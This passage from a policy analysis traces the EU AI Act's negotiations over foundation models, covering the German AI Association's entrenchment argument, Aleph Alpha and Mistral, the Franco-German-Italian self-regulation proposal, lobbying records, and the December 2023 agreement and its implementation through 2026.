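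The association had a much stronger case on small models. Start-ups building them were unlikely to challenge OpenAI, but one that spent €100,000 training a modest foundation model would also have needed a quality management system costing more than twice as much.

LEAM's machine also shows how far a European developer could go before reaching the compute threshold in the final Act. OpenAI's GPT-3, which started the boom in 2020, took about 3.14 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. The LEAM study estimated that a run of that size would take 1 to 1.5 weeks on its machine. This implies that the chips would run at 25 to 37 percent of their peak speed of about 312 trillion operations per second each, which is plausible for a large training run.

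The Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about 32 times GPT-3's total:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.14 × 10²³) ≈ 31.8

The same machine would therefore have needed some 32 to 48 weeks to reach the threshold, working only on a single model. At LEAM's yearly cost, that time would have cost €58 million to €88 million. In practice, a shared centre would never have given one project so much time, so its models would have stayed well below it.

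Soofi S did. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.9 × 10²³ FLOPs

This is about a twentieth of the threshold. Article 28b, which had no threshold, would have covered Soofi S in full.

### Who would have had to change most

Small companies might also have been further than large ones from meeting the Parliament's requirements. In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (June 2023), the Stanford University researchers Bommasani, Klyman, Zhang and Liang graded ten developers on twelve requirements from the Parliament's draft, with up to four points for each. Aleph Alpha scored 5 out of 48, the lowest of the ten. OpenAI scored 25 for GPT-4 and Google 27 for PaLM 2.

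On these numbers, Article 28b would have required far more of Aleph Alpha than of its American rivals. But company size does not explain the ranking. The best score, 36, went to BLOOM, an open model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. EleutherAI, a small non-profit, scored 29, while Anthropic, which had far more money, scored 7.

The high scorers all published a lot about their models. The researchers relied on public information, so Aleph Alpha may have done better work than it disclosed, and it could have earned some of the missing points easily. LEAM's institute would have had a head start because it already planned to develop its models in the open.

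The association's experts had also pointed to the burden of EU data protection law, and there is good evidence that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favoured large companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used, such as those for advertising or measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained market share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted among advertising suppliers.

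This is the best support for the entrenchment claim, although the mechanism differs. Bienert expected compliance costs to weaken small developers, but here customers moved to large suppliers. Under Article 28b, a company like super.AI that could not check whether its supplier complied might likewise have preferred OpenAI to a small European developer simply because OpenAI could afford more lawyers. The documentation that the article required would have reduced that advantage.

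### Aleph Alpha and Mistral after 2023

Aleph Alpha gave up competing with the largest developers within a year of the political agreement on the Act. In September 2024 Jonas Andrulis told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps governments and companies use AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which did not apply until August 2025, may already have influenced his plans, but the reason he gave was commercial.

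In April 2026 Aleph Alpha announced a merger with Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for companies and governments. Cohere (2026) announced the signed agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026). The deal is in effect a takeover (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026), and it still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed. Aleph Alpha still trains models, and in October it released Kolibri, a model for German-language work in public administration and industry.

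Mistral, by contrast, kept attracting investment under the same law. It raised €105 million in June 2023, the week of the Parliament's vote, and another €385 million that December, days after the political agreement. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 中财网. The open letter's warning that investors would withdraw their capital from European models did not come true for Mistral.

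Mistral also depended on US technology companies. In February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and offered the new Mistral Large model through its cloud service Azure. Mistral did not publish the model's weights. The partnership gave Mistral computing power and access to Microsoft's customers.

The two companies fared very differently under the same law, so the Act cannot be the main reason for the gap between them. Their histories are much weaker evidence on whether both would have grown faster without the Act, because no comparable European developer is outside its reach. Their histories also cannot settle the argument about Article 28b, which never became law. When investors put €385 million into Mistral in December 2023, they already knew that the EU had agreed on different rules.

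## The German, French and Italian push for self-regulation

Spain turned the tiered plan into a draft text on 5 November 2023, and the negotiations broke down within a week. Under the draft, every developer of a foundation model would have had to document the model's performance and limits and prove that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that the negotiators were still arguing over who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

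On 9 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models in a working group of the Council. On Friday 10 November, the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because Spain had no clear mandate to negotiate, Table.Media reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, attended the meeting. He later said he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10 percent at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

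### A code of conduct in place of legal duties

On 18 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, which argued that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The three governments were willing to regulate general-purpose AI systems but not the models inside them. Under their proposal, for example, the Act would cover ChatGPT, the application, but not GPT-4, the model behind it (Meyer, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, 2023).

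For foundation models, the governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", which could follow the principles that the G7 countries were drawing up. The mandatory part was that developers make available a model card for each foundation model, describing how it works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments said developers already reported information such as the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming for security. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report breaches to this body, which would make suspected violations public.

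The plan included no sanctions at first. The governments would consider them only after an observation period, and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct this. An analysis and an impact assessment would also have to come first. Until then, a developer that published no model card would risk little more than bad publicity, so the plan had little means of enforcing the rules it called mandatory. Any later sanctions would apply only to breaches of transparency, so a developer that openly described a poorly secured model would not face them.

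The governments' rejection of tiers is harder to explain, since the stricter tier would mainly have affected American companies. According to The Decoder, the governments feared that rules binding only the major providers could reduce trust in smaller European ones. On this reasoning, exempting European developers from duties would harm them, because customers may prefer a supplier that has to meet a standard. This is almost the reverse of the entrenchment claim, in which the duties themselves do the harm. The concern about trust is a reason to bind all providers, but a poor reason to choose a code without sanctions.

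Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said he was very pleased with the agreement, and Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, said it could balance AI's opportunities and risks (Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023)). The Parliament's negotiators were less pleased. On 15 November, three days before the paper appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, said the Act could leave the details to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario" (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*).

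The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and combined the governments' model cards with Spain's tiers. All developers would be legally required to document their models, and those whose models posed a systemic risk would face additional monitoring. The Commission initially wanted to measure that risk by computing power. The compromise reduced codes to non-binding guidance on how to comply. The three institutions discussed the text on 21 November, and Kohn and van Neerven describe it as the new basis for the talks.

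### The association's statement of 30 November

German business was divided over the governments' plan. Bitkom supported it outright. The BDI and its French counterpart, MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose a two-tier approach, as Table.Media reported the day before the joint paper appeared. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, was more cautious. It did not want to release developers from all responsibility and insisted that the G7 code should not replace transparency requirements for foundation models.

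Bitkom also joined 32 other industry bodies in DIGITALEUROPE's statement of 23 November, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). The signatories wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency standards, and warned that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. This is a weak argument against duties on model developers, because the company that sells the product pays that cost and might pay less if the developer had to supply the documentation it needs.

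The German AI Association did not sign that statement. In its own statement a week later, it agreed with the three governments that the Act should focus on high-risk uses, but it did not endorse self-regulation. It supported "the spirit" of the Commission's compromise insofar as developers would have obligations towards the companies that build on their models, and it asked for a clearly defined list of minimum requirements. It again rejected tiers based on computing power and argued, with its member developers in mind, that existing EU law already dealt adequately with copyright. It urged the negotiators to reach agreement on 6 December.

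The association was thinking of deployers like those Sina Youn of super.AI had described in July. If the developer provides too little documentation, a company with a high-risk product may have to pay for expensive workarounds and still carry a liability risk it cannot judge.

The association expected some deployers to give up on the technology for that reason. It thought others would turn to developers with enough money to offer indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's legal liability for what the model produces. It expected European developers to lose customers and the richest companies to become more powerful.

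In June the association had warned that duties on developers would help large US companies. In November it reversed the argument, warning that a lack of documentation would help the richest developers. Both warnings can be true, because writing documentation once may cost a developer much less than it saves hundreds of customers. If so, the effect on competition depends on which duties the law contains, and a general warning against regulating models is too crude.

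The association had also become more sceptical about stricter duties since October. The European AI Forum had not opposed tiers as such that month, and had accepted outside tests and audits for closed models. In November the association objected to singling out models with "systemic risk" while there were no clear and lasting criteria, and it did not repeat the Forum's call for outside tests. The October text was written jointly, which may explain part of the difference.

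The association wanted its minimum requirements to apply to "a clearly specified and defined set" of developers but did not suggest how to define it. Without a measure of size or capability, the law would have to cover every developer, including the small ones that the association wanted to protect.

### The case for binding developers

Critics of self-regulation argued that a duty to disclose a model's unfixed problems makes sense only for its developer, because a company that pays for access to GPT-4 cannot learn which problems OpenAI's testers found and left unfixed.

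The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized companies, made this case for much the same kind of business as the association represents. It wanted compliance handled "at the source", as Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) reported, and warned that weak duties for very large models would leave smaller companies unable to comply. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, the alliance called for outside assessments of the dominant developers and lighter treatment for start-ups. It proposed identifying dominant developers by computing power and the number of end users and business users.

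The alliance's plan answers the entrenchment claim better than self-regulation does. If the worry is that compliance costs would crush small developers, the law can place those costs on large ones. The alliance agreed with the association that lawmakers should essentially regulate uses, and made an exception only for models that dominate the market. But under its plan, deployers would have had no guarantee that a small European model was properly documented, and might have gone to OpenAI for the reason the association gave.

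The distinction between the technology and its uses was also less clear than the governments suggested. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on powerful AI, pointed out in *Protect the EU AI Act* that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models. A model that customers pay for is a product on the market, even if nobody has built an application on it.

The lack of sanctions drew the sharpest criticism. Bareis (2023), a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, asked in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement. He argued that the three governments would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies. He overstated when he wrote that the plan contained no external check, since the governments had proposed a body that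 could check the model cards and had left open the possibility of later sanctions. He also campaigned on the issue, asking fellow researchers in *Help against watering down the AI act!* to sign a petition for rules on foundation models.

On 28 November, AI experts wrote to the German government, warning that if the Act dropped foundation models, a weakened or failed law "would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted by Bareis). Two days earlier, the AI4People Institute had published a letter to the leaders of France, Italy and Germany. AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023) dismissed self-regulation as "NON-regulation". According to Davies (2023) in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, AI4People warned in the letter that companies left to regulate themselves might put profit before public safety. However, the fear of failure gave both sides leverage,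 because the Parliament could also have caused the Act to fail by insisting on Article 28b.

In the Parliament, Axel Voss of the centre-right EPP group opposed the governments' paper, although he had earlier been sceptical of a plan to classify systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. He argued that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act", as Meyer quotes him. Article 28b would have required much more than that, but Voss was right that the two sides' positions overlapped. Both wanted developers to document their models, and they disagreed mainly about whether the law should require it and whether the most powerful models needed stricter treatment.

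### Who influenced the governments

The association and the three governments made the same central argument, but so did much of the industry. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that it should regulate the risk of applications and not the technology, and OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The Commission had also built its 2021 proposal around uses. The shared argument is therefore very weak evidence that the association persuaded the governments.

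Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economics minister Robert Habeck and Wissing all took part in such meetings. Jonas Andrulis also attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg in August. In lobby papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the application of models. In France, Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former digital minister with close ties to President Macron.

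Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". The group campaigns against corporate influence on EU law and wanted stricter rules for these models, so its conclusion deserves more caution than the list of meetings. A meeting proves that a lobbyist had access to a minister, but the minister may already have agreed with the lobbyist. In January 2023, for instance, months before Article 28b existed, Wissing had already begun warning against an AI Act that relied mainly on bans, as the CDU/CSU-Fraktion noted in its July motion.

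The best evidence that lobbying had an effect comes from France. Stanislas Polu, founder of the start-up Dust, attended a dinner with Macron alongside Mistral. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes nothing comparable from Germany. Andrulis said that "a lot of work" had led to improvements in the Act "on the finish line", but did not say whose work it was.

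Neither of the group's two accounts mentions the association, but there are some indirect connections. Bienert and Abbou had signed the June open letter, which O helped to initiate. The economics ministry, which had commissioned the LEAM study, was one of the two ministries formally responsible for the AI Act. In a motion, the opposition CDU/CSU group used the study's figures on American and Chinese dominance and asked the government to support LEAM or AI projects on existing supercomputers. But the motion also proposed stricter duties for very large developers, an idea that the governments rejected in November.

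The German lobby register lists the association as a client for lobbying on the AI Act, but the 2025 entry concerns Germany's implementation of the law, not the 2023 negotiations. The association's November statement came out twelve days after the joint paper, so it cannot have prompted the paper. The association helped spread an argument that was already popular, but these records do not show that it changed the German position.

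The lobbying records also count against Bienert's prediction that large companies would ask for regulation to protect themselves. *Byte by byte* reports that Google urged the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. In October Microsoft asked for rules that covered only the most capable models, which would have burdened Microsoft's partner OpenAI and spared most of its European competitors. Corporate Europe Observatory also cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that US companies seemed to lobby less towards the end because Mistral was lobbying for them.

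### The December agreement and what followed

Negotiators settled the terms for general-purpose models by the early hours of 7 December, before resolving their dispute over police uses of AI (IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*). All developers of such models would have transparency duties, including providing a detailed summary of the content used for training. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, assess risks, and report incidents and energy use. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, only GPT-4 met the 10²⁵ FLOPs threshold for this tier at the time.

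The final Act contains the binding rules for models and the second tier that the three governments had opposed. But the agreement was much easier on small developers than Article 28b, because the duties to test models and assess risks now applied only to the upper tier. Arthur Mensch of Mistral called the Act "perfectly manageable" for his company, and Andrulis said the current version was fine.

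In its press statement *EU AI Act* (2023) of 10 December, the association welcomed the agreement as a step towards legal certainty and noted that it was in some respects lighter than the Parliament's position. It still objected to the compute threshold, partly because developers were moving towards smaller models that need less hardware, and found many of the additional criteria too vague. Robert Kilian, a board member, said the association would look closely at the rules on passing information to deployers, and regretted that the negotiators had not committed the EU to funding AI research. Bienert doubted that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, would be enough to help start-ups reach the market.

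In January 2024, when Germany's approval of the Act was in doubt, the association warned against letting it collapse. KI Bundesverband (2024) criticised the Act's definition of AI but asked whether failure might do more damage. European elections were approaching, and a delay could have left companies uncertain for months about how to introduce AI products. When the Council adopted the Act that May, Abbou called uniform implementation across the member states the key to its success (KI Bundesverband, *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union*, 2024).

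The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A month earlier, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed it. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply to all developers of these models, and the Commission can fine them under the Act from August 2026. The three governments had instead wanted a code first and sanctions perhaps later.

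By 2026 the association was focusing on how Germany would apply the law. In February it welcomed the government's plan for a central contact point at the Federal Network Agency, and asked for uniform enforcement across the German states, standard templates for small companies and clear guidance on how the Act fits with data protection law (KI Bundesverband's *AI Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026)). In June the Commission appointed Kilian to the AI Act Advisory Forum, where he represents the association and its more than 650 member companies (KI Bundesverband (2026)). The forum advises on applying the Act, including the technical standards that small developers lacked in 2023.
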